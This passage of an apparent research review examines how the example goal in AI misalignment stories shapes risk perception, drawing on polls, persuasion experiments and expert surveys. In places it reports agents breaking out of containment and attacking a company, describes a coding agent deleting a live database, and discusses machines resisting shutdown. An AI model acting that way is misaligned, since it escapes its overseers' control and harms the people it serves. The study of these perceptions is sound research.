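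One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. They may have found it compelling as an argument about music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. If ratings of how compelling an argument is can differ this much from what people believe, the low score for extinction in the campaign test is a poor guide to whether people think extinction is likely.

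In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same estimate before and after reading, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rise, excluding the decoy, was about 1.3 percentage points. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human activities getting out of hand, followed by arguments about dangerous new agents. The usual paperclip story is of the second kind. But each argument had only about 45 readers, so the ranking could easily change if the poll were repeated.

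The answer format made a big difference. Some people typed a number, some used a slider, and some chose from buttons marked with ranges such as 5% to 25%. People with buttons gave substantially lower estimates, even before reading anything. Two of the buttons were for chances below 5%, which may have made very low answers look normal. People with sliders changed their answers more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place.

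In the first round, the pollsters listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. After the pollsters removed the counterarguments, estimates went up on average. A writer who tells the paperclip story and then fairly lists the objections to it may therefore leave readers less worried than before. That may be reasonable if the objections are good, but it would distort an experiment that included more objections to one goal's story than to another's.

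### A story that had already happened

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes some of the few tests in which plausibility was the main difficulty. In a dial test, focus group participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for AI safety rules, and held separate sessions for conservative and liberal men and women.

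In the July 2026 round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and attacked another company. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of future catastrophes no longer seemed to them like implausible scaremongering.

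Participants took the danger seriously even though the agents' goal, passing a test, was mundane. A trivial goal may therefore be much less of an obstacle when the story is true.

This is weak evidence, because Engagious changed other things between the rounds. In the August script, it also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it is dehumanizing. These changes, or the different dates, could also explain the different reactions. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to hear about the incident or the warnings and keep the rest of the script the same.

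Engagious also found in the first round that participants supported its proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Together with the campaign test, this suggests that support for regulation is a particularly bad measure of how likely people think misalignment is.

### How many people a direct test would need

To run the missing experiment, a researcher could write several stories for each goal, keeping the builder, takeover and ending the same, and assign readers to them at random. The smaller the difference the goal makes, the more readers the experiment needs. Experimenters commonly aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists.

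To compare the averages of two equal groups at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

The table applies this to effects from related experiments. The two from *The As-If Machine* are the effects on people's attitudes of working with an AI to write a personalised story about a risk, compared with reading an expert's story on the same topic.

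| Comparison | Effect size d | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| *The As-If Machine*, satellite security | 0.54 | 55 |
| The effect Carro and Lagnado planned for in their later studies | 0.5 | 64 |
| A small effect by the usual convention | 0.2 | 400 |
| Bingaman and colleagues, hopeful sentence against warning | 0.17 | about 550 |
| *The As-If Machine*, science funding | 0.16 | 625 |
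| A very small effect | 0.1 | 1,600 |

It seems most sensible to assume that changing the example goal has an effect of 0.2 or less. Bingaman and colleagues got 0.17 by comparing a promise of progress with a warning about the end of humanity, and two stories about a deadly machine differ much less than those messages do. The experiment on individual victims of AI, which also compared similar stories, found a difference of at most 0.1 standard deviations. But these experiments measured support or concern, and nobody knows whether the choice of goal affects plausibility more strongly. A small pilot could cheaply provide a rough estimate.

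*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much bigger change in opinion. The median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% over an evening talk and discussion at Harvard, though attending such an event is not comparable to reading a story with one word replaced.

Comparing paperclips, cancer and war requires three groups, with a total of 1,200 people to detect an effect of 0.2 or 4,800 to detect an effect of 0.1. A careful researcher would also correct for comparing three pairs of goals. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by three changes the formula to about 21/d², which raises the totals to roughly 1,600 and 6,300. Samples this large are expensive but feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for one of their experiments.

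Testing whether a goal affects some readers differently from others takes many more people than testing its average effect. Suppose the gap between the cancer and paperclip stories is 0.2 larger among people who have never heard of the paperclip maximizer than among people who have. If the two groups are equally common, detecting this difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gap of 0.2, or 1,600 for each goal. Comparing the groups may be more interesting than measuring the overall gap, because opposite reactions could cancel out in the average.

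Asking for an estimate both before and after the story can reduce the number of participants needed. If the two estimates correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the required sample. But people who have just given a number may repeat it, as most of AI Impacts' participants did, and that could hide a real effect of the story.

Adding a group that reads something unrelated would show whether any of the stories changes opinions at all. The experiment in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* gave one group an essay unrelated to AI risk. It also removed the authors' names from the essays, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written theirs. Removing names would be sensible when testing the paperclip example too, since some readers will associate it with Yudkowsky or Bostrom and judge it by what they think of them.

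Effect sizes are hard to interpret without units. If people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which is only a guess, an effect of 0.1 would be a difference of 2.5 points between two goals. The average rise of 1.3 points in AI Impacts' poll would be an effect of about 0.05, and a two-group experiment would need 6,400 people in each group to detect it. Few writers would choose their example because of a one-point difference, so a researcher might reasonably decide not to look for effects that small.

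A negative result is also useful only if the sample is large. With 50 readers for each goal, an observed difference of zero would still be compatible with a true effect of nearly 0.4 in either direction. With 400 readers the margin shrinks to about 0.14, and with 1,600 to about 0.07.

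## What opinion surveys show about fear of AI

Polls are the best guide to what people believe about AI before anyone gives them an example, because most respondents have not just read a story about paperclips or a cancer cure. Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but far fewer think it is likely to wipe out humanity. When asked what could go wrong, people tend to point to misuse or mistakes rather than to a machine with its own goals.

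### How worried people are

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

People can easily answer yes to this question because it covers anything AI "could potentially" do, however unlikely, and does not specify how AI would threaten anyone. Those who fear an engineered virus, a war between robot armies or a paperclip maximizer can all answer yes.

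In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten also said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. Respondents could therefore have chosen "too fast" because they feared for their jobs as well as because they feared extinction.

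The answer options also affect how many Americans appear enthusiastic about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans' overall opinion of AI, all with randomly selected participants, and found that negative views were more common than positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center survey, 9% were more excited than concerned, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 37% chose the middle option. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

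Reports of these polls often make the public sound more certain than it is. Roser goes from saying that 73% are concerned about human survival to saying that 73% believe there is a risk. The second claim nearly follows from the first, since people seldom worry about things they consider impossible, but the risk they have in mind could be tiny. On September 16, 2026, Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune published *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which reported that about two thirds warned of a "moderate risk". The two articles probably describe the same poll, but people can see a moderate risk without being afraid.

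American opinion is also unusually negative. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones. In *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, by the polling company Ipsos, 35% of Americans called AI's present effect on society negative and 10% called it positive, while most thought it was mixed. Nearly all the experiments on AI risk messages had American or British participants, so their results may not apply where people start out more hopeful.

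### Concern, probability and priority

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, about the probability of extinction and the importance of AI as an issue (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In almost the same week, YouGov (2026) asked Americans whether they agreed with a claim about AI as an existential threat.

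| What the question measures | Result | Pollster or reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 73% are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Probability | 27% of voters say humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Jain, May to June |
| Agreement that AI is an existential threat | 22% agree and 50% disagree | YouGov, May to June |
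| Importance | 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues | Jain, May to June |
| Support for regulation | 86% would make AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |

The figures for concern and probability are consistent. A patient with a 5% chance of dying in an operation will probably survive but has good reason to be very concerned, and people can feel the same way about AI. Some of the gap may also reflect a change in opinion, because the Hugging Face incident and a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents came between the two polls.

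The share of voters who put AI among their top two issues is harder to explain. According to Jain, 25% of voters think extinction is likely but don't put AI in their top two. That leaves only about 2% who think extinction is likely and do put AI there. They make up roughly 7% of those who think extinction is likely, compared with 6% of voters in general. Rounding makes the 7% uncertain, but voters who expect AI to end humanity seem hardly any more likely to treat it as a priority.

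In the title, Jain goes too far by saying that these voters don't care. A voter who can pick only two issues may care about AI and still choose the cost of living and healthcare. Others may expect extinction to be a long way off, or think that no politician can prevent it. Some people who tick "likely" in a poll may also not really believe it, since their answer has no consequences for them.

Support for regulation is higher than any measure of fear. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported safety standards and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% supported the standards without that concern. Americans have other reasons to want rules. For example, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

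### What people think would go wrong

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents harming it. Fifty-two percent said humans, 33% said AI agents, 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

A forced choice like this doesn't show how many people are worried about both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Many of those who chose misuse in Quinnipiac's poll must therefore have been worried about this too.

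But even the 33% may not all accept the argument for misalignment. A person who fears autonomous agents might picture a robot that breaks down, a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its creators, or a weapon that selects its own targets as its owner intended. None of these fears depends on the claim that almost any goal gives a machine reason to seek power.

A better question would ask about goals directly. California Insider's *Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* reports that 76% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop objectives that humans did not explicitly specify. That is close to the idea of inner misalignment, but the respondents were the outlet's own readers, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of public opinion. Roser gives an example of how polls of volunteers can mislead. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under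 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%.

Open questions are useful because they don't suggest an answer. In August 2025, the polling company Civiqs asked Americans to explain in their own words why AI was unsafe. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that two thirds did not trust AI to be safe. The main reasons they gave were about inaccuracy, so many people evidently consider an AI unsafe if it gets things wrong.

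### A chatbot at a trivia night

People's expectations also depend on where they imagine the AI being used. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked 960 Americans to imagine using a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each participant read one of 24 everyday situations, most based on real incidents. About half read only the situation and described what could go wrong, while the others also read what went wrong.

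Participants who had to think of a failure themselves most often mentioned poor-quality answers (27.8% of responses) or made-up information (26.7%). They rarely mentioned malicious use. Li and colleagues suggest this may be partly because most situations put the participant in the role of the user, and few people imagine themselves acting maliciously. Participants also had little reason to think of a takeover, since Waso was an ordinary chatbot and 93% of them already used generative AI. The study shows which failures people associate with familiar tools, and they may expect different ones from a superintelligence.

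Two of the situations are particularly relevant to choosing an example goal. In one, someone preparing a trivia night asks Waso for African countries beginning with K, and it fails to name Kenya. In the other, someone cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks for nut-free recipes, and Waso suggests one that contains nuts. Li and colleagues classify both as the same failure of common sense, but participants associated the first with the spread of false beliefs and the second with bodily injury.

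Participants in the study tended to name similar harms whether or not they had read about the failure. They seem to have inferred what kind of harm to expect from the setting alone. If the same is true of misalignment stories, readers may think of dead patients when they learn that an AI works in cancer research, before it has done anything, but only of lost jobs or defective paperclips when it works in a paperclip factory.

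### Sixteen worries and one familiar argument

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, then authoritarian control (Travis M., *Study Report*). Job losses ranked fourth, autonomous weapons sixth, and the gradual handing over of control to AI seventh. Superintelligence ranked 13th, ahead of low-quality AI content, relationships with AIs, and the suffering of AIs.

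Superintelligence still averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), as did every other problem except AI suffering. The top three problems scored reliably higher than superintelligence, but many of the middle scores were too close to rank with confidence. People who worried about one problem tended to worry about the others (average correlation 0.48), so a high score for superintelligence may partly reflect general unease about AI.

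More participants reported high concern about AI's effects on society (55%) than about its effects on their own lives (35%). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found a similar difference, with 40% expecting a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting one on themselves. Human extinction would kill the respondents too, so the gap suggests that many people who say they are worried about AI in general are thinking of something less than extinction, or of something that happens to other people.

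The study also included an experiment in which about half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each problem, and the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence gives the standard misalignment argument, using the example of an inventor who tells the machine to "make as much money as possible".

Average concern across the 16 problems was 0.14 points higher among people who read the longer descriptions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Travis M. concludes that detailed framing of the risks doesn't increase concern. With about 200 people in each group, however, the experiment was likely to detect an effect only if it was about d = 0.28 or larger. The report also doesn't give a separate result for superintelligence, so the misalignment argument could have changed people's minds even if the descriptions of plagiarism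 and bad search results had no effect.

Making money is as unemotional a goal as making paperclips, but everybody knows a company that would ask for it. A researcher could directly test how the choice of goal affects perceptions of risk by replacing money in the text with paperclips or a cancer cure.

### Likely but not so bad

A survey of how the Japanese public perceives AI risks, *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査* (Tanibe [谷辺], 2026), measured perceived likelihood and perceived severity separately. Tanibe points out that someone who is unworried about an event may think it won't happen or may not mind if it does. In December 2024, 1,000 people rated nine ways in which AI developers might use or lose personal data, scoring from 1 to 5 how likely each was and then how bad it would be for society.

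Average likelihood ratings ranged from 3.61 to 3.86. Badness ratings varied three times as much, from 3.20 to 3.97. Participants rated developers training AI on what people type into it as both the most likely event and the least bad. They rated a leak caused by a cyberattack as the worst. The three events rated most likely were also the three rated least bad.

In a study by Li and colleagues, participants similarly rated injuries and deaths as less likely than other harms. Those ratings may be accurate, since physical harms are the rarest kind in public reports of AI incidents. But they also suggest that a story with a worse ending may not seem more probable.

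Tanibe also found that participants who thought AI makes more ethical decisions than humans do considered data leaks less bad, although a leak does the same damage whatever the AI is like. Tanibe suspects that people's general image of AI influences how they see particular risks. If so, readers who admire a machine for trying to cure cancer might rate the resulting catastrophe as slightly less bad than an identical one in the paperclip story.

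When Tanibe asked about six broader risks, people were most inclined to agree that AI would bring risks nobody had anticipated. Almost 66% thought so, and this worry ranked above job losses. It was modestly stronger among those who thought AI follows rules more closely than humans do, perhaps because they expect a rule-bound machine to act inappropriately when its rules don't fit the situation. The factory version of the paperclip story relies on the same intuition, so some people may have it before they hear the story. The participants came from an online panel, so the percentages may not hold for Japan as a whole.

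### What made Americans more concerned

Concern about AI has risen since the early 2020s, but it is not clear that warnings about misalignment, or the examples used in them, caused the rise. The longest series of comparable answers comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel.

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
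|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The paperclip example was about 20 years old by then. It may have reached many new people that year, but so did chatbots, fake images and predictions of mass unemployment. News coverage of AI also grew enormously.

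Pew also changed its wording. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognizing speech or pictures as examples of what they do. That description sounds less alarming than "AI" does now, so the change in wording could explain part of the difference between the 2021 and 2026 results.

Surveys also differ on how attitudes have changed recently. Pew's figures stayed flat from 2023, while Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The two organizations ask different questions, and neither asks about extinction.

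In one survey series, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A memorable story about a dangerous machine should frighten some people in both groups, so liberals were more likely reacting to something conservatives saw differently, such as the Trump administration's support for the AI industry.

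The same political shift appears in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence barely moved.

### Who has heard of the paperclip machine?

None of these polls reports how many people know the paperclip example. That number would limit how much the example could have contributed directly to public fear. If, hypothetically, one in ten American adults had heard of it, it could directly account for at most 10 of the 73 percentage points in Quinnipiac's poll, even if all of them were concerned only because of it. Its indirect influence could be greater, because researchers and journalists who found the example persuasive may have warned everyone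 else in different words.

The Rutgers survey found a gap between what people know about AI and what they think they know, so some people asked whether they recognize the paperclip machine would probably say yes without having heard of it. A pollster could estimate how many by including a made-up thought experiment in the list. It would also be worth asking those who recognize the paperclip machine which version of the story they know.

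## How experts respond to the examples

Many AI experts hardly know the argument behind the paperclip machine. Nobody seems to have compared experts' reactions to different example goals. But several researchers have asked experts what they find unconvincing about AI risk, and the answers are seldom about the goal.

AI experts have very different jobs. Machine-learning researchers build and study AI models. Safety specialists study how such models could go badly wrong. Scholars of AI's social effects work in fields like law, media studies and sociology, and many study how AI is already affecting people.

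The largest surveys have been of machine-learning researchers. One of them, in 2023, asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer was 5% and the average was 16.2%. The average is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

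### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these different answers. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The 111 who took part were about two thirds academics, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the project.

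Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and certain answers tended to go together. Some saw AI as a tool and tended to say that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people might fail to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

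The paperclip story assumes that the machine is an agent. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will object to that assumption whatever the machine's goal is, so replacing the paperclips with a cancer cure would probably do little to persuade them.

The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
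| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The figures for safety researchers should be treated with caution. Every average that Field gives for them is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven people answered. The industry averages similarly suggest that 14 people answered.

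All three professions gave similar answers about self-preservation drives. Overall, 51% of participants agreed that such drives will emerge, which is close to the claim that a paperclip maximizer would resist shutdown. The professions disagreed much more about whether people could turn off a machine that resisted. A writer addressing machine-learning researchers may therefore need to spend less time explaining why a machine would try to survive and more time explaining why nobody could stop it; neither explanation depends much on the example goal.

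Fewer participants knew the technical name for this idea. When Field asked about instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which makes them sound less informed than they were.)

People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of -0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it, and safety researchers do both as part of their job, so including them in the sample would help produce such a correlation. Field also found that 29% of people who knew the term agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest, but only about 23 people knew the term,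 so this difference could easily be due to chance.

Field also asked participants for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. Another said the mistake was to expect danger from a rogue AI when harm is more likely to build up slowly, through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons. Others thought the misconception was that catastrophe is impossible, or that people who warn of it are talking only about language models.

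These are selected answers, so they don't show how common each view is. None mentions paperclips or a machine with a single goal. The first participant rejects the story of a conscious machine that turns on us. The paperclip example is well suited to correct that story, because a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips plainly has no grudge against anyone.

### Does an AI have "its own goals"?

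*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dispute in a broader group. Between September and November 2025, the researchers consulted 272 experts from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. They ran three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers.

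One of its 24 risks was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, and 125 of them claimed expertise in this one. On average, they put the chance of it causing catastrophic harm within five years at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before, and 9% if they took practical, affordable precautions. These figures are not comparable with the 5% median for extinction, because "catastrophic" here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

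Some experts doubted that the risk made sense. One wrote that no AI tool is yet advanced enough to create its own goals. Another argued that any harm would come from the human values imprinted in a model, not from the model's own goals.

A third expert thought this view of goals was too narrow, and described a coding agent whose user asks it to move a company to a different database system. As part of a subtask on a checklist it wrote for itself, the agent deletes data from the company's live database. The user never wanted this, so the expert was willing to say that the agent was pursuing a goal that conflicted with a human one. The mistake might cost a small company a few thousand dollars. The same mistake with a national database of airline passengers would cause mayhem, and an AI running laboratory experiments might create a deadly virus while trying to solve a human problem.

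The example of an agent that deletes a database by mistake starts with an error that programmers can easily believe, then makes the consequences worse in stages. It avoids the question of what a machine "really" wants. But an agent that makes a mistake has no reason to stop anyone from correcting it, so the example leaves out the part of the paperclip argument where the machine resists correction.

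The name of the risk may have caused some of the disagreement. "Its own goals" suggests a machine with private ambitions, but the definition shown to experts includes misaligned behaviour that people introduce during design, so an expert could accept the definition and still reject the name. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, describing AI in human-like terms made little difference to ordinary readers, but some experts evidently argue about such terms. A writer could avoid that argument by describing the machine's behaviour without attributing desires to it.

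Another expert on the panel expected trouble from many narrow systems, each with a goal such as maximizing profit, increasing user engagement or managing a power grid. These could cause many smaller misalignments, with real economic and social damage. For someone with this view, changing the goal from making paperclips to curing cancer doesn't help, because both stories are about a single superintelligence.

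Saeri and colleagues point out that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. They also found that experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including misalignment, than about risks like cybercrime.

### Less likely, but worse

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared how 119 academic AI experts and the 1,100 Germans from their earlier survey rated the same statements. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from -100 to 100, where a higher number means more likely, riskier or more positive.

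| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood (experts / public) | Personal risk (experts / public) | Overall view (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | -76 / -20 | 31 / 42 | -81 / -43 |
| considers humans as a threat | -47 / -12 | 23 / 39 | -78 / -43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | -24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | -51 / -46 |
| knows everything about me | 35 / 44 | 74 / 61 | -63 / -47 |

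Experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity, but they viewed that outcome more negatively.

Experts rated the personal risk from an AI that knows everything about them much higher than the risk from one that destroys humanity, presumably because they expect the first and not the second. If researchers asked them only how risky a paperclip maximizer is, many would probably give a low rating, which would hide how terrible they think the outcome would be.

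The public's view of human extinction is oddly mild, at -43. The public's average answers were closer together than the experts' on most statements, perhaps because some people took the statements less literally or answered carelessly. The expert figures are also less precise than they look, because each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts rated each one. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and 11 of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

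Brauner and colleagues found that perceived benefit was about three times as important as perceived risk in predicting experts' overall opinion of AI, and about twice as important in predicting the public's. An attractive goal such as curing cancer might therefore improve experts' opinion of an imagined machine even more than the public's, though the researchers asked about AI in general, not stories.

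### What machine-learning researchers like to read

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave 28 authors from three leading machine-learning conferences eight short introductions to AI safety, some written and some on video. Participants rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

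A series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt did best overall. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI did worst, and an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard did only slightly better. In their comments, participants often objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear. They wanted evidence and the views of AI researchers.

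Neither the paperclip story nor the usual cancer story would satisfy these readers, since both are speculative. But the ratings are weak evidence about what makes an argument persuasive, because the eight introductions differed in subject and length as well as style. All participants went through them in the same order. They could also see who had made each one, so they may have been responding partly to a respected name. One of the eight was a talk by Gates, who also ran the study.

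The ranking is also uncertain. Steinhardt's series averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, but one reader calculated that a gap at least this large would occur about 29% of the time if the true averages were equal.

A more basic problem is that Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anyone had changed their mind. People can find an argument compelling without being persuaded by it, as AI Impacts' decoy argument about music showed. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, several readers pointed out that Steinhardt's series says little about AI risk, so researchers may have liked it because it gave them nothing to dispute.

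Field later ran a better test, randomly assigning participants to one of four readings and asking about their beliefs before and after. One reading was an essay by Stuart Russell, who also wrote the best-known cancer story. The others were Bill Joy's warning about new technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants found Russell's essay the most convincing, but none of the readings changed beliefs by a statistically significant amount.

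The readings may still have differed in how persuasive they were. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading if the groups were equal. By the formula for comparing two averages, groups of 22 give good odds of detecting only a very large difference, about d = 0.85. Asking for beliefs beforehand would improve those odds somewhat, but the survey could still easily miss a realistic effect.

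The objections Field quotes are similar to those in the earlier study. One participant complained of dramatic storytelling without evidence, and others objected to predicting the future by extending the line on a graph. Changing the example goal, whether to paperclips or to something more emotionally moving, would not address either objection.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a bigger change of opinion at a March 2026 talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions afterward.

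About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by only one range. The average rose by about six percentage points, and 61% gave the same answer both times.

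| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates the most, as expected, since they had the most to learn. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, but there were only ten of them. Even if each had the same 22% chance of raising their estimate as people who had heard a great deal about the topic, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did. Two lowered their estimates, which is far too few to show that the event made experts less worried. The self-described experts also may not be machine-learning researchers.

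Everyone in the survey had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate was already ten times the one from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. A talk might have a very different effect on people who had no interest in the subject or thought it was nonsense.

There was also no control group. The arguments may have changed people's minds, but some may have given a higher answer because they had just spent an hour listening to a persuasive speaker and guessed what he hoped to hear. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who left early or lost interest were mostly unconvinced, the results would overstate the effect. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the study, were also the moderator and the speaker. A fairer test would randomly assign people to this talk or to one on another subject, and have someone else run the survey.

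Newcomers' responses are more useful than experts' for choosing an example goal. If making paperclips and curing cancer have different effects as examples, the difference is probably easiest to find among people who have never heard the argument. An experiment on safety specialists would be close to useless, since most of them formed their views on the paperclip example long ago.

### Scholars who want ordinary stories

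Some scholars of AI's social effects would rather have fewer stories about superintelligence. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022), in *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, report interviews from the summer of 2020 with 25 academics in fields ranging from computing to literature. All of the academics thought it unhelpful that popular stories present AI as either a magical solution to the world's problems or a terrible threat. They wanted more stories about everyday uses, such as gardening, cleaning and caring for the elderly.

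The paperclip story involves an everyday product but has a spectacular ending, so it is still the kind of story the experts complained about. The cancer story might be worse, since it begins with a magical solution and ends with a terrible threat. One interviewee pointed out that the same technology can detect movement in military drone video and help interpret hospital scans. A writer who uses medicine as the hopeful example and war as the frightening one could imply that the danger depends on which industry uses the technology.

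These academics were describing how they believed stories affect the public, and Chubb and colleagues did not test whether stories mislead people. Hoes and Gilardi later found that headlines about extinction did not consistently reduce concern about AI's immediate harms.

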